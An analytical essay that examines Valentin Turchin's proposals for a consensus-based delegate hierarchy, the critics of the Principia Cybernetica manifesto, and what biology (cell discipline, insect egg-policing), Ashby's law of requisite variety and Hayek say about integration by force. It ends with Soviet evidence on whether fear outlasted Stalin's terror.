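Russia had already tried delegates and recall. Under the constitution of 1918, villagers and townspeople elected local councils, or soviets, which sent delegates to a series of congresses at higher levels. The highest, the All-Russian Congress of Soviets, elected a Central Executive Committee of at most 200 members, which appointed the government. Voters had the right to recall a deputy at any time. The constitution denied the vote to employers, private traders and clergy, among others, and gave towns much more weight than the countryside, but on paper its pyramid of councils looked a good deal like Turchin's.

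The pyramid of soviets gave voters no control over the government. In the spring of 1918, the Bolsheviks dissolved several local soviets in which their rivals had won, and in June they expelled the Mensheviks and the right and centre factions of the Socialist Revolutionaries from the Central Executive Committee. In 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, and the Red Army crushed them. The constitution of 1936 kept the right of recall but replaced the pyramid with direct elections, in which the ballot listed one candidate.

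Close ties would have helped with some of this. Villagers who voted by show of hands in front of a party official could hardly judge a candidate freely, and a delegate to a provincial congress might be a stranger to most of the people he represented. People who have known someone for years can tell whether he keeps his word, and they may also speak more openly. *Making Sense of Small Groups as Drivers of Cultural Evolution*, an introduction to recent research, argues that trust, moral commitment and the enforcement of norms evolved in small face-to-face groups rather than in large institutions. The police would find it harder to place an informer among old friends than in a crowded hall, though they could still recruit one of the friends.

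Turchin's requirement of consensus would also prevent a small faction from taking control, which is a risk in indirect elections. If groups of five chose by majority, three members could outvote the other two at each level. With fourteen levels, which cover 6.1 billion people, a faction with three supporters in each of the right groups could choose the top delegate. It would need only 4.8 million people, less than a tenth of one percent of the population. Under consensus, each member of every group has a veto, so no such faction can take over without everyone's agreement. However, one stubborn member can deadlock a group and leave it without a delegate.

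Close ties have drawbacks of their own. Joslyn's examples of Western institutions built from v-bonds include businesses and professional organizations "that recruit by nepotism", and he doesn't appear to mean it as a criticism. Soviet citizens used personal connections to get scarce goods, university places and jobs, and local officials covered up for one another. A group of friends may be especially unlikely to recall a delegate who steals on their behalf.

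The Bolsheviks defeated the soviets because they had armed men and were willing to use them against an elected body, not because voters knew too little about their delegates. Nine friends who decide to recall a ruler face the same difficulty. Turchin's plan would give people better delegates and better information about them, but someone outside the hierarchy would have to enforce a recall. That requires courts and soldiers who obey the rules even when the ruler tells them not to.

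The delegation itself raises another difficulty. The *Chronicle* issue that summarized Turchin's book also described *Metapolitics*, a historical work that Igor Yefimov wrote under a pseudonym. Yefimov argued that people get tyranny when they try to escape responsibility for their country's fate by handing it to a strong man, and democracy when they accept it. In a hierarchy of tens, most people would make one political decision, choosing a friend as their delegate, and leave everything else to people they had never met. Whether they still felt any responsibility for the country would depend on how much the delegate reported back to them.

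### The reviewers and the "metaparty"

Western critics of the enlarged English edition of *The Inertia of Fear*, published in 1981, saw Turchin as unsympathetic to Western politics. In *The Institutionalization of Values*, Turchin (1982) quoted three of them and wrote that he was surprised. Joshua Rubenstein, in *The New Republic*, compared him to Alexander Solzhenitsyn and detected "a fundamental distrust of conventional politics". David Paul Rebovich, in the magazine *Worldview*, conceded that Turchin advocated democratic rights but thought he had "little affection for Western-style liberalism". Michael Scammell wrote in the London *Times* that Turchin disagreed with political pluralism.

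These three charges are different. Rubenstein's is hard to dispute, because in the delegate hierarchy nobody campaigns, no parties compete, and voters never choose between rival leaders. The comparison with Solzhenitsyn is less apt. Solzhenitsyn looked to Russia's religious past and had suggested that the country might need authoritarian rule for a time, while Turchin wanted gradual democratic change.

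Rebovich's charge also has some merit. Liberals usually think that a state should let people pursue their own ideas of the good life, and Turchin had attacked individualism. But someone can oppose individualism and still defend everyone's right to speak and to leave the country, and Turchin had lost his career defending such rights.

Scammell's objection is the most serious for a plan that promises freedom. If a woman disagrees with the nine people closest to her, she can veto their delegate but can't get one of her own. In a country with parties and a secret ballot, she can vote with millions of strangers who agree with her, and her family need never know. The ties that Turchin valued for their warmth can make it harder to dissent, and a minority spread thinly across many groups might never get a delegate past the first level.

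Hannah Arendt had faced much the same problem in *On Revolution* (1963), where she praised the councils that formed in Russia in 1917 and in Hungary in 1956. She imagined a government in which each council chose delegates to the one above, and acknowledged that this would mean the end of general suffrage as people understood it. She plainly had no sympathy with totalitarianism, which suggests that a dislike of mass elections is poor evidence of such sympathy.

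Turchin's reply appeared in the November 1982 issue of *Worldview*. In *Correspondence*, the theologian Robert Imbelli and the Harvard law professor Harold Berman responded to his call for a consensus on ultimate values. Turchin wanted an "intellectual and spiritual integrator of society", a role the Church had once filled, and he gave it to a body he called a "metaparty" or "metachurch". According to Berman, Turchin held that a society needs shared ultimate values, institutions to protect them, and a "metaconsensus", meaning agreement that there ought to be agreement on such values. By Imbelli's account, Turchin grew gloomier towards the end of the article, observing that the contemporary West distrusts integration and treats ultimate values as a private matter.

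Turchin's metaparty was a strange answer to the charge that he opposed pluralism, because Soviet readers already had a party that called itself the mind, honour and conscience of the age. The metaparty would differ from that party if it had no police, people could ignore it, and others could found a rival. But a body that integrates a whole society can't easily have rivals, since two such bodies with different values would leave the society divided.

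Imbelli sympathized with the aim. He thought that all institutions embody values, and that only a tired liberalism could object to trying to agree on those that serve the common good. But he wanted to know which values these were and who would discern them. He considered the metachurch utopian, and recalled the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that anyone who wants to start a new religion on very general ideas must be content to wait a thousand years. Imbelli preferred to reform the church he had, which he said might mean openly opposing the prevailing consensus.

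Berman made a deeper objection, arguing that the United States already had everything Turchin asked for. Americans were "united in our acceptance of disunity", they shared values such as individual freedom and privacy, and their opinion leaders served as a metaparty through the courts, schools and press. He thought the country had held together partly because its people were sceptical of philosophies of integration. If he was right, free integration already existed in 1982, and it looked like the pluralism that the reviewers had accused Turchin of rejecting.

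Berman also warned against demanding agreement without naming the values to agree on. Italians and Germans between the wars heard that they needed a single will above all, and then a leader decided what that will should be. Berman said that Turchin wanted the opposite, but his warning is still a good one, because Turchin's socialism leaves the good of society vague. This makes it tolerant, since each socialist may define that good as he likes, but it would also let someone else define it for everybody.

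### The synthesis of 1989 and the "human plankton"

Turchin and Joslyn returned to the problem in the Principia Cybernetica manifesto of 1989. They still thought that people could reconcile integration with freedom, as cells had done in organisms, and said that humanity's fundamental challenge was to achieve "an organic synthesis" of the two.

By then Turchin and Joslyn had a much more literal kind of integration in mind. They expected integration in width, in which existing cultures would grow together into a world society with a world government, and integration in depth, in which people would connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings". They thought a person is a form of organization that could outlast the material it is made of, so those who joined could become immortal. They admitted these ideas were still abstract and vague.

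Turchin and Joslyn wrote in their manifesto that "the integration we speak about can only be free". They inferred that only a small part of mankind would probably take part, because people differ in how much they want immortality. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton". This unintegrated humanity "will not be able to compete with the integrated part", they wrote, and the integrated part would ultimately control the universe. The plan was a considerable retreat from the integration of mankind, since the delegate hierarchy had included the entire population.

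A choice can be hard without being forced. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by asking whether a proposal leaves a person better or worse off than he would otherwise have been. The first person invited to join a super-being plainly receives an offer, because he can refuse and go on as before. But each person who accepts makes the super-being stronger, and those who refuse late live in a world that others control. Nobody has threatened them, but refusal now carries a disadvantage that it did not carry for the first person. Soviet citizens knew a mild version of this. Joining the Communist Party was voluntary, and most adults never did, but in many careers nonmembers could not rise far.

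How free the choice would be depends on what people who integrate owe to those who don't, which the manifesto barely addresses. Turchin and Joslyn ask everyone to act so as to preserve the species and the ecosystem, which would protect the unintegrated as a population, much as conservationists protect whales. They give the unintegrated no vote in the world government and no veto over the super-beings' decisions. They also describe no way to leave a super-being after joining, which makes the freedom to join worth much less. The word "free" therefore applies only to the decision to join. Turchin and Joslyn could reasonably have called the integration itself free, even if most people felt some pressure to join, had they included a vote, a veto and a right to leave.

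The prediction of hopeless competition may be wrong anyway. Turchin and Joslyn supported it mainly with an argument about space travel. A voyage to a distant star might take ten, twenty or fifty generations, and they thought mortal people would never undertake one, because whoever makes a decision has to be rewarded for it. But in the same document they wrote that the wish to contribute to something lasting probably underlies all the major creative feats of history. That wish might also lead some mortals to begin such a voyage, just as people built cathedrals they would never see finished.

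People who liked the idea of a global brain, a single intelligence formed by computers and their users, also worried about what they might lose. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, reports an exchange from November 1999 on a mailing list Heylighen had set up. Leor Gruendlinger wrote that before becoming part of a "cyber-brain" he would like to keep his autonomy, "or at least lose it in stages". He imagined people first living like ants, committed to the colony but still free to move and act on their own, until they trusted the system enough to let a chip manipulate their senses. Steve Wishnevsky replied that people had lived inside larger minds for thousands of years, namely bureaucracies, churches and empires. Goertzel found this too comforting. For him the question was how much control the new system would have, and whether it would be another odd social institution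 or something that invades people's minds.

Gruendlinger's stages make the problem of choice harder, because someone may agree to each small step for good reasons and still arrive at a condition he would have refused at the start. By then he may be unable to want anything else. Turchin's own advice never to cut off a possibility irreversibly would require that people be able to go back at every stage, including the last.

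### Goguen's attack

Joslyn and Turchin posted the manifesto to CYBSYS-L, an electronic mailing list on cybernetics and systems, in the autumn of 1989. The response was sometimes very heated, and Goguen, a prominent theorist of programming languages, was the most outspoken critic. Heylighen and Joslyn recount in *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1993) that he took the words "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. This account comes from the project's defenders, and Goguen may have objected to more than the vocabulary.

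Joslyn and Turchin replied that human freedom was essential to their philosophy and that readers should take "control" and "hierarchy" mainly in an abstract, technical sense. They added that a metasystem transition increases a system's freedom.

The first part of this is fair up to a point, since an engineer who says that a thermostat controls a room is not making a political claim. But the manifesto applies the same words to people and predicts a world government, so their technical meaning is also a political one in the passages that alarmed Goguen.

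The claim about freedom confuses the freedom of a whole with the freedom of its parts. An animal that can learn has more ways to behave than one that can't, and Turchin was right to call this a gain in freedom for the animal, but its individual nerve cells become no freer. The manifesto itself defines control as what happens when a will constrains the freedom of a system by the actions it chooses. By that definition, a new level of control over people takes some freedom away from them, whatever its effect on the society they form. The Soviet Union could do many things that no collection of separate villages could, such as building a hydrogen bomb, but these abilities did not make the villagers free.

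Turchin's answer, which he had given elsewhere, was that the new abilities of the whole must arise through the free creative acts of its members. But the definition of a metasystem transition does not guarantee that people building a society will meet this requirement. A theory that treats new levels of control as good in general needs a further rule for rejecting the bad ones, so Goguen's suspicion was reasonable even if he was wrong about what Turchin wanted.

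Goguen also objected to the project's search for consensus. He thought that all opinions are valuable and that nobody should privilege a single viewpoint. Heylighen and Joslyn found this harder to answer, and reported that others made the same complaint, mostly people who thought that knowledge is relative or that societies construct it. They replied that a variety of opinions produces nothing new until people confront one another, and that people who don't at least try to agree will stick to what they already think. They did not intend to impose a consensus and didn't expect to reach a complete one in the foreseeable future. Anyone could add a dissenting idea to the project's website, if only as a "discussion node". But they held that a society, like a scientific discipline, needs a broad consensus on fundamentals to advance.

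The more modest half of this reply is convincing, because people who argue in the hope of agreeing often think of things that neither would have thought of alone. Gordon Pask, the cybernetician who developed a theory of conversation, welcomed the project enthusiastically. The half about society is more doubtful. Scientists agree on a good deal, but they also compete, and a minority that refuses to be persuaded sometimes turns out to be right.

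The project's own history is a small test of its method. Goertzel observed that by 2000 the ideas on its website were basically those it had started with, although some were clearer and had found practical uses. An admirer, he saw signs of new thinking about the global brain on the associated mailing list. He also guessed that Turchin would have doubted that averaging everybody's glib opinions could lead to deep understanding, which fits Turchin's preference for small groups over mass votes. A decade is a short time in philosophy, and most websites don't last that long. Still, the new ideas seem to have come from the mailing list, where people were arguing, rather than from the website, which was meant to record their agreement.

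### Heylighen's forecast of freedom

Heylighen took up the charge again in March 2000 in *The superorganism*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page subtitled "a totalitarian collective?" He called this the most common objection to viewing society as a single organism, and considered it wholly misdirected. His main argument was a forecast that the superorganism would come about through existing trends toward more freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralization. He argued that people can choose among more kinds of education and work as society becomes more differentiated, and can move, speak and buy more freely as communication and transport become easier.

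Heylighen admitted that integration might bring new constraints, but expected them to fall mostly on the powerful. He reasoned that when organizations depend on one another, none can easily dominate the rest, and a would-be Stalin or robber baron has less room for abuse. This holds if the dependence is mutual. But a company that controls a network everyone needs may be able to replace any one of its customers while none of them can replace it, and integration then increases its power over them.

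Heylighen attributed the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein to the selfishness of individuals or small groups who wanted to keep their privileges, and saw nothing especially modern in them except better propaganda and methods of control. Turchin thought that a totalitarian state also exploits a real human need to belong to something larger. If Heylighen is right, people who sincerely want integration have little to fear from themselves, but if Turchin is right, they should worry most, because they feel that need. Turchin's explanation better fits the many early communists who were not after privileges.

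Heylighen added that Soviet planners lacked feedback because they gave orders with little regard for the results. They could not work out, for example, how many left shoes people needed. He also rejected the fear of a collective in which everyone thinks alike, such as the Borg, the race of cyborgs in *Star Trek*. He argued that such a collective would be inefficient, partly on the basis of Ashby's law, roughly the principle that a controller needs as much variety as the problems it faces. Even an ant colony finds food most efficiently when some ants stray from the trail. He suggested that people dislike comparisons with insects because insects are dumb, and asked whether anyone would rather be a cockroach, which he took to live alone, than a termite. But efficiency gives a collective a reason to let its members stray only while this is useful to the collective, and the straying ant is still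 looking for food for the colony.

The forecast is the part that can be checked against later events. It looked sensible in 2000, because dictatorships had fallen in southern Europe, Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Asia and Africa over the previous 25 years. The trend has since reversed. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates political systems every year, reported in March 2025 that the world had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. It was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Nearly three quarters of the world's people lived in autocracies.

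Over the same period the world became far more connected. Fewer than one person in ten used the internet in 2000, and about two in three did by 2024. Democracy is still more widespread than it was when Turchin wrote *The Phenomenon of Science*, and these figures don't show that connection caused the decline. But Heylighen had expected integration and freedom to grow together automatically, and for much of this century only integration has grown. Turchin thought people have to make freedom a deliberate aim while they integrate, and his view fits this record better than the reassurance his colleague offered on his behalf.

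## What biology and control theory say about integration by force

Turchin and his colleagues argued against forced integration with an example from biology and a reason from cybernetics. The example is the cell, which joins an organism and, as Turchin saw it, goes on living much as before. This turns out to be a bad example for his case. The cybernetic argument, that a central controller with few responses can't cope with a varied world, is better, but it counts against clumsy government more than against tyranny.

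### What a cell loses by joining a body

In Turchin's analogy, cells keep two functions, exchanging matter with their surroundings and reproducing by division. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen counted Turchin among the writers who had revived the comparison of society with an organism. He complained that most such descriptions are only metaphors and don't analyse the mechanisms.

Turchin was right about the exchange of matter, since every living cell in a body takes in nutrients and gets rid of waste, but he was mostly wrong about division. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) explains that the body strictly suppresses cell division except in stem cells, their immediate descendants and a few tissues that regenerate, such as the liver. Several overlapping checks govern the cell cycle, and a cell that starts to multiply out of turn normally either dies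 or stops dividing for good. Cells also die as a routine part of building and maintaining the body, and some mammalian cells die unless other cells keep sending them signals to survive. In most animals, only the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, can leave descendants that outlast the body.

Cells in bodies are also simpler inside, probably because other cells have taken over some of their work. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, found fewer kinds of parts in the cells of animals and land plants than in free-living cells. Mature human red blood cells, for example, have no nucleus.

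Cancer occurs when a line of cells escapes these restrictions. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of cooperation that every complex body needs: controlled division, controlled death, sharing of resources, division of labour, upkeep of the material between cells, and staying close together. Cancer cells break down all six. Those that spread to other organs, for example, no longer stay with their tissue. Complex multicellular life evolved at least ten separate times, and the paper reports cancer or something like it in all of these lineages. Propagandists have often called dissidents a cancer, and Turchin's analogy rather helps them, because a cell that regains its old freedom to reproduce forms a tumour.

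Size makes this worse. An elephant has far more cells than a person, and so more that could turn cancerous, yet elephants die of cancer less often. According to *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019), one probable reason is that elephants have several copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one, and elephant cells self-destruct much more readily when their DNA is damaged. If this carried over to societies, a larger union would need harsher discipline.

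The cells of a body, unlike the people in a state, are normally clones. Ågren and colleagues point out that organisms able to live only as multicellular bodies have evolved only where the group grows from a single cell, so that its members share the same genes. When a skin cell dies, the germ line still carries those genes. A person who gives up his life or his work for the state has no such copy, and he also has wishes, which a skin cell doesn't. The analogy between a body and a state therefore doesn't justify subordinating people, but it also can't show that nature preserves the freedom of the parts.

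### Policing among bees and wasps

Insect societies are a closer comparison, because their members are separate animals that are not clones. Worker bees, ants and wasps can often lay eggs without mating, which develop into males, but in many species hardly any workers do. Perhaps workers pass on more of their genes by raising the queen's offspring, who are their close relatives. If so, they should lay the fewest eggs where they are most closely related to each other. Or perhaps laying is pointless because their nestmates destroy the eggs.

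Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared these explanations in ten species with one queen per colony, the only ones with the necessary data. They measured how effective policing was by comparing how often workers' eggs and queens' eggs survive. If a worker's egg is a tenth as likely to survive as a queen's, policing is 90 percent effective. The share of laying workers came from dissections, in which a worker counted as laying if her largest egg cell had reached half the size of a mature egg. Relatedness is a number from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones.

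| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness of workers | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 100% | 0.46 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 94.1% | 0.71 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 92.6% | 0.71 | 5.7% | 11.3% |
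| Tree wasp | 92.2% | 0.68 | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 0.62 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 72.3% | 0.58 | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Asian paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In species where policing is at least 98 percent effective, fewer than 3 percent of workers lay eggs when there is a queen, compared with 5.7 to 32 percent in the other species. The correlation between the effectiveness of policing and the share of workers that lay is −0.94, and a result this strong would arise by chance about four times in 100,000. More workers lay in species where they are more closely related, which is the opposite of what voluntary sacrifice would predict. Both results held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for some of the species sharing recent ancestors.

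When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops and the share of workers that lay eggs rises about 500-fold. Across species, kinship does have the expected effect in queenless colonies, with fewer workers laying where they are more closely related. Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen changes more than the policing. Still, honeybee workers are the least related in the table, and it is hard to see how kinship alone could explain why only 0.07 percent of them lay when the colony has a queen.

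The same two biologists worked out how many workers ought to lay if nothing stopped them. In Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, the answer for large colonies comes to

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. For full sisters, with *r* = 0.75, this is 14 percent. For honeybees, whose queens mate with about ten males, it is 54 percent, not wildly above the 36 percent in the table. The formula is only rough, because paper wasps lay at more than twice the predicted rate even with a queen present. But if *r* is 0, as in a colony of strangers, it gives 100 percent. Every worker would lay and none would work.

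Coercion begins before the insects are adults. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by what they feed them. Only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen, although more than half would if they could choose. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't control which larvae become queens, and up to a fifth of the females do. The colony needs only one or two queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

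Some insects evade the controls. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees do not recognise as a worker's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who has been eating their eggs. When honeybee policing fails badly, colonies can collapse.

Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. Atkinson's *Insect policing carries costs* reported on a study of 50 species by Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller, who concluded that the harm egg-laying workers do to the colony mattered more than relatedness. Ratnieks and Wenseleers replied with a larger comparison in which relatedness did matter, though they admitted that much of the variation remained unexplained. The dispute doesn't affect the lesson for Turchin, because on either account the harmony of modern honeybee colonies is largely due to the destruction of eggs.

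### Whether any natural union was free

The origin of insect societies fits Turchin's view better. A distinct worker caste seems to have evolved only in species whose queens mated with a single male. The first helpers were therefore raising full brothers and sisters, who were on average as closely related to them as their own young would have been. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion played a significant part at that stage, and elaborate policing probably came later. But this is also a warning about free integration, because a union can begin without force and come to depend on it many generations later, when its members can no longer live any other way.

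Unions between unrelated partners may be a better guide to human society, since most citizens are not related to each other. One such union produced the complex cell. Mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell nucleus or disappeared, leaving only a few dozen in the mitochondria of most animals, so they can no longer live outside the cell.

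Unlike the mitochondrion, the cleaner fish has kept its independence and can leave. It eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, and if it bites a client's flesh instead, the client may chase it or go to another cleaner next time. This is about as close as nature comes to a free contract. But no new level of control appears above the two fish, so their relationship isn't a metasystem transition and doesn't create the kind of genuine new whole that the mitochondrion belongs to.

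A beehive is still not a dictatorship, because honeybee workers police one another by destroying each other's eggs, without direction from the queen. People also enforce cooperation on each other, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that coercion among humans often prevents exploitation, whereas in insect colonies it typically creates inequality. They cite a comparison of 15 small-scale societies in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative behaviour more. Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* likens this mutual monitoring to the way insects enforce sterility, and suggests that people have an inborn fear of ostracism. It also says that people integrate only half-heartedly because, unlike a sterile caste, they still compete to have children.

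Nearly every lasting society uses some force, so the presence of force can't by itself make an integration false. It matters more who restrains the people who use it. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models this problem in human institutions, where enforcers strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to rob everyone else. In the model, enforcers can keep one another honest if each has a reputation to lose. A single party that controls the police, the courts and the newspapers has removed most of the people who could keep it honest. This political objection to the Soviet state is better than any Turchin could draw from cells.

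### No free individuals to begin with

The cell analogy also assumes that individuals existed before the whole they formed. Free-living cells did come before bodies, which is why McShea could compare them. Turchin put human history in the same order, with intelligence before society. But if mind and culture arose together, as Joslyn objected, there was never a population of free individuals who could later form a society. Joslyn added that even other primates may have a rudimentary culture of learned behaviour passed from one generation to the next.

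Turchin himself supplied evidence for this objection. When he argued that spiritual values are not part of human nature, he pointed to children who had grown up among animals and never became "full-fledged people". Most such stories are poorly documented, but deaf children without early access to a sign language often struggle with language for life, which supports the same conclusion. Turchin also wrote that the inborn human ability to control one's own associations needs society to complete it, so integration helps to form the creative person it must not crush.

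In Turchin's history of the mind, social norms came first and people only later learned to question them. So in his account, freedom of thought is something that some societies developed after people had lived for a very long time without much of it, not something that people had before society and must protect from it. Biology doesn't guarantee that it will last, and a state that suppresses it won't necessarily break down for biological reasons.

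However, Joslyn's objection helps Turchin argue against individualism. Nobody consents to learning a first language, which is about the most thorough integration anyone undergoes, but people could hardly disagree about politics without it.

### Ashby's law

William Powers, an American control theorist, defined control as requiring a goal, a sensor, a way to compare the sensor's reading with the goal, and a way to act on the difference. He found all four in individuals but not in society as a whole, and so denied that societies have any control of their own, as Heylighen and Donald Campbell recount in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*. A centrally planned state comes closer to his definition than most societies do, so it is reasonable to ask what control theory implies about such a state. Its plan serves as the goal and official statistics as the sensor, while ministries compare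 the two and issue orders.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the most relevant result in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, and it is the one that Heylighen invoked against the Borg. In its simplest form it is

*H(E)* ≥ *H(D)* − *H(R)*.

*D* stands for the disturbances a controller must handle, *R* for its responses, and *E* for the resulting outcomes. *H* measures variety in bits, and for *N* equally likely possibilities it is the base-2 logarithm of *N*. A perfect controller would produce the same desired outcome whatever happened, so *H(E)* would be zero. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes.

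Suppose a ministry of agriculture faces 1,000 equally likely local conditions, each a different combination of soil, weather and labour, and has 50 standard orders. Then *H(D)* is 9.97 bits and *H(R)* is at most 5.64, which leaves at least 4.32 bits of variety in the outcomes. Since 4.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 20, there will be at least 20 different outcomes. Counting gives the same answer. With 1,000 conditions and 50 orders, some order has to serve at least 20 conditions, and by assumption it has a different effect in each. Since each order can produce the intended harvest in only one condition, the ministry will get that harvest in at most 50 of the 1,000 conditions.

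Local discretion can close the gap. If farm managers may adapt each of the 50 orders in 20 ways, there are 50 × 20 = 1,000 possible responses. *H(R)* then rises to 9.97 bits, and the lower limit on *H(E)* falls to zero. This makes complete success possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a manager can still choose the wrong option.

These numbers rest on the strong assumption that each of the 1,000 conditions needs a different order. Two farms with slightly different soil may respond equally well to the same order. If the conditions fall into 50 groups, and every condition within a group needs the same treatment, 50 orders are enough. To apply the law to a real country, one would have to know which local differences affect the result, and the formula does not provide that information.

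### Feedback and dispersed knowledge

A controller doesn't have to foresee every disturbance if it can measure the results. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, whether someone opened a window or the sun went in. Similarly, a planner could order more shoes when the queues outside shoe shops grow. Heylighen thought Soviet planning lacked this kind of feedback.

Ashby's law still applies to a controller that uses feedback. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't cool a room in a heatwave, however accurately it measures the temperature. Feedback also corrects an error only after it has occurred, since the room has to cool a little before the heating comes on. If the measurements arrive late, the corrections can do harm. For example, when a shower responds slowly, someone may turn up the heat a second time before the first change takes effect, and the water then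 gets too hot.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners misunderstood the economic problem when they treated it as a calculation with known quantities. Much of the knowledge an economy uses is about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and no one person has all of it. Official statistics can't replace it, because they add together things that differ in ways that matter.

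Hayek's example of a solution was the price of tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could copy this by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. The board would have had feedback, but Hayek expected it to adjust prices more slowly than a market and to miss many local differences.

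Hayek's difficulty would remain even if Ashby's disappeared. A ministry with 1,000 different orders has enough responses for 1,000 conditions, but it still has to know which order to send where. A farmer may be unable to put what he knows into a report, or may discover it only when he tries something. This is a difficulty even when the amount of information is small, since ten bits are enough to pick out one condition in a thousand. Better monitoring, including by machines, could bring more of this knowledge to the centre, though presumably not what nobody has discovered yet.

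Neither argument shows that order requires an absence of control. Heylighen and Campbell observe that a competitive market also constrains people, because a seller whose prices differ too much from everyone else's goes broke. Unlike in a ministry, no one person decides what the constraint will be.

### How a ruler can live with the law

In Ashby's formula, *R* counts responses regardless of who makes them or what rights they have. The farm managers with 20 options satisfy the law even if they can't vote, publish a newspaper or leave the country. Chile under Augusto Pinochet let private firms set most prices while the secret police tortured and killed his opponents. Ashby's and Hayek's arguments give a ruler a reason to delegate economic decisions, but not necessarily to hold elections.

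A ruler can also satisfy Ashby's law by reducing the variety of the people he rules. Turchin accused the totalitarian state of "smoothing out differences" among people, but under that law this is a sensible technique. If the state can make 1,000 kinds of district behave like 50 kinds, its 50 orders will be enough to control them.

Much of this is harmless. When everyone drives on the same side of the road, drivers have less variety to cope with and can travel more freely. But uniformity can cause problems later. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and manage. The first planting did very well, but the next often did badly because the old forest's variety had kept the soil fertile and limited damage from pests and storms.

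The best version of Turchin's argument in Ashby's terms is based on the fact that people are a source of responses as well as of disturbances. A state that makes its citizens alike is easier to run, but it has fewer ideas to draw on when a war, a new technology or a crop disease creates an unfamiliar problem. How much this matters depends on how often such problems arise, so an isolated country with weak neighbours might get by for a long time.

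A state that gives its physicists freedom and everyone else very little has a parallel in the immune system. During an infection, certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate. Those whose antibodies best fit the invader multiply, and most of the others die. Such a high mutation rate would be dangerous in other cells but is useful in these, where selection is strict.

Political freedom does clearly aid control in one way, by helping bad news reach the centre. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press, partly because newspapers report hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it. In China during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961, when tens of millions of people died, frightened or ambitious local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain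 based on their figures. The reports had become alike while conditions in the villages still varied, so in Ashby's terms *H(D)* was as large as ever, but the government had lost sight of it.

The Communist Party nevertheless stayed in power. Ashby's law applies to whatever outcome the controller is trying to hold steady, so a ruler can fail to control the harvest and still keep power.

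## Soviet evidence on whether fear outlives terror

*The Inertia of Fear* takes its title from Turchin's explanation of why people in the Soviet Union obeyed. Stalin's mass terror taught them to keep quiet and do what others did. They kept doing so after it ended, because they were still afraid and because everyone around them seemed to be obeying too. This would help explain why Turchin expected Soviet totalitarianism to become static. If he was right, the country's unanimous meetings and elections were mostly a performance, and its people were much less united than they looked.

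In physics, inertia keeps a moving body moving when nothing pushes it. Taken literally, Turchin's title, *The Inertia of Fear*, would mean that people keep obeying even when nothing threatens them any longer. The Soviet authorities convicted 3.8 million people of "counter-revolutionary" crimes between 1921 and 1953, according to *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression* (Zhukov and Talibova, 2018). The terror subsided after Stalin's death, and Khrushchev dismantled the camp system, but the secret police stayed. In the 1970s the KGB relied heavily on the "prophylactic" chats mentioned in the Bukovsky Archive, in which an officer warned someone to stop what he was doing. The KGB counted about 63,000 such warnings from 1971 to 1974, against 2,400 prosecutions of every kind. People who kept quiet in 1975 may therefore have been influenced by memories of the terror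 of 1937, by a colleague's recent summons from the KGB, or by both.

### What a dissident could see

When Turchin's institute denounced him in 1973, he could see who spoke against him and who stayed silent, but not what the silent ones would have done if speaking had been safe. His case also fits poorly with the idea that fear persisted through inertia, because he lost his career, which gave colleagues who saw it happen a new reason to be afraid.

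Witness accounts also have a more general weakness. Obolonsky, in *Sovetskii rezhim* (The Soviet Regime), quotes the French historian Marc Bloch's warning that a good half of what people think they saw is what others saw. A known dissident like Turchin also hears from an unusual set of people, since the contented and the very frightened both avoid him. Even when Turchin was right that a colleague didn't believe his own words, he could not easily tell whether the colleague said them out of fear left over from the terror.

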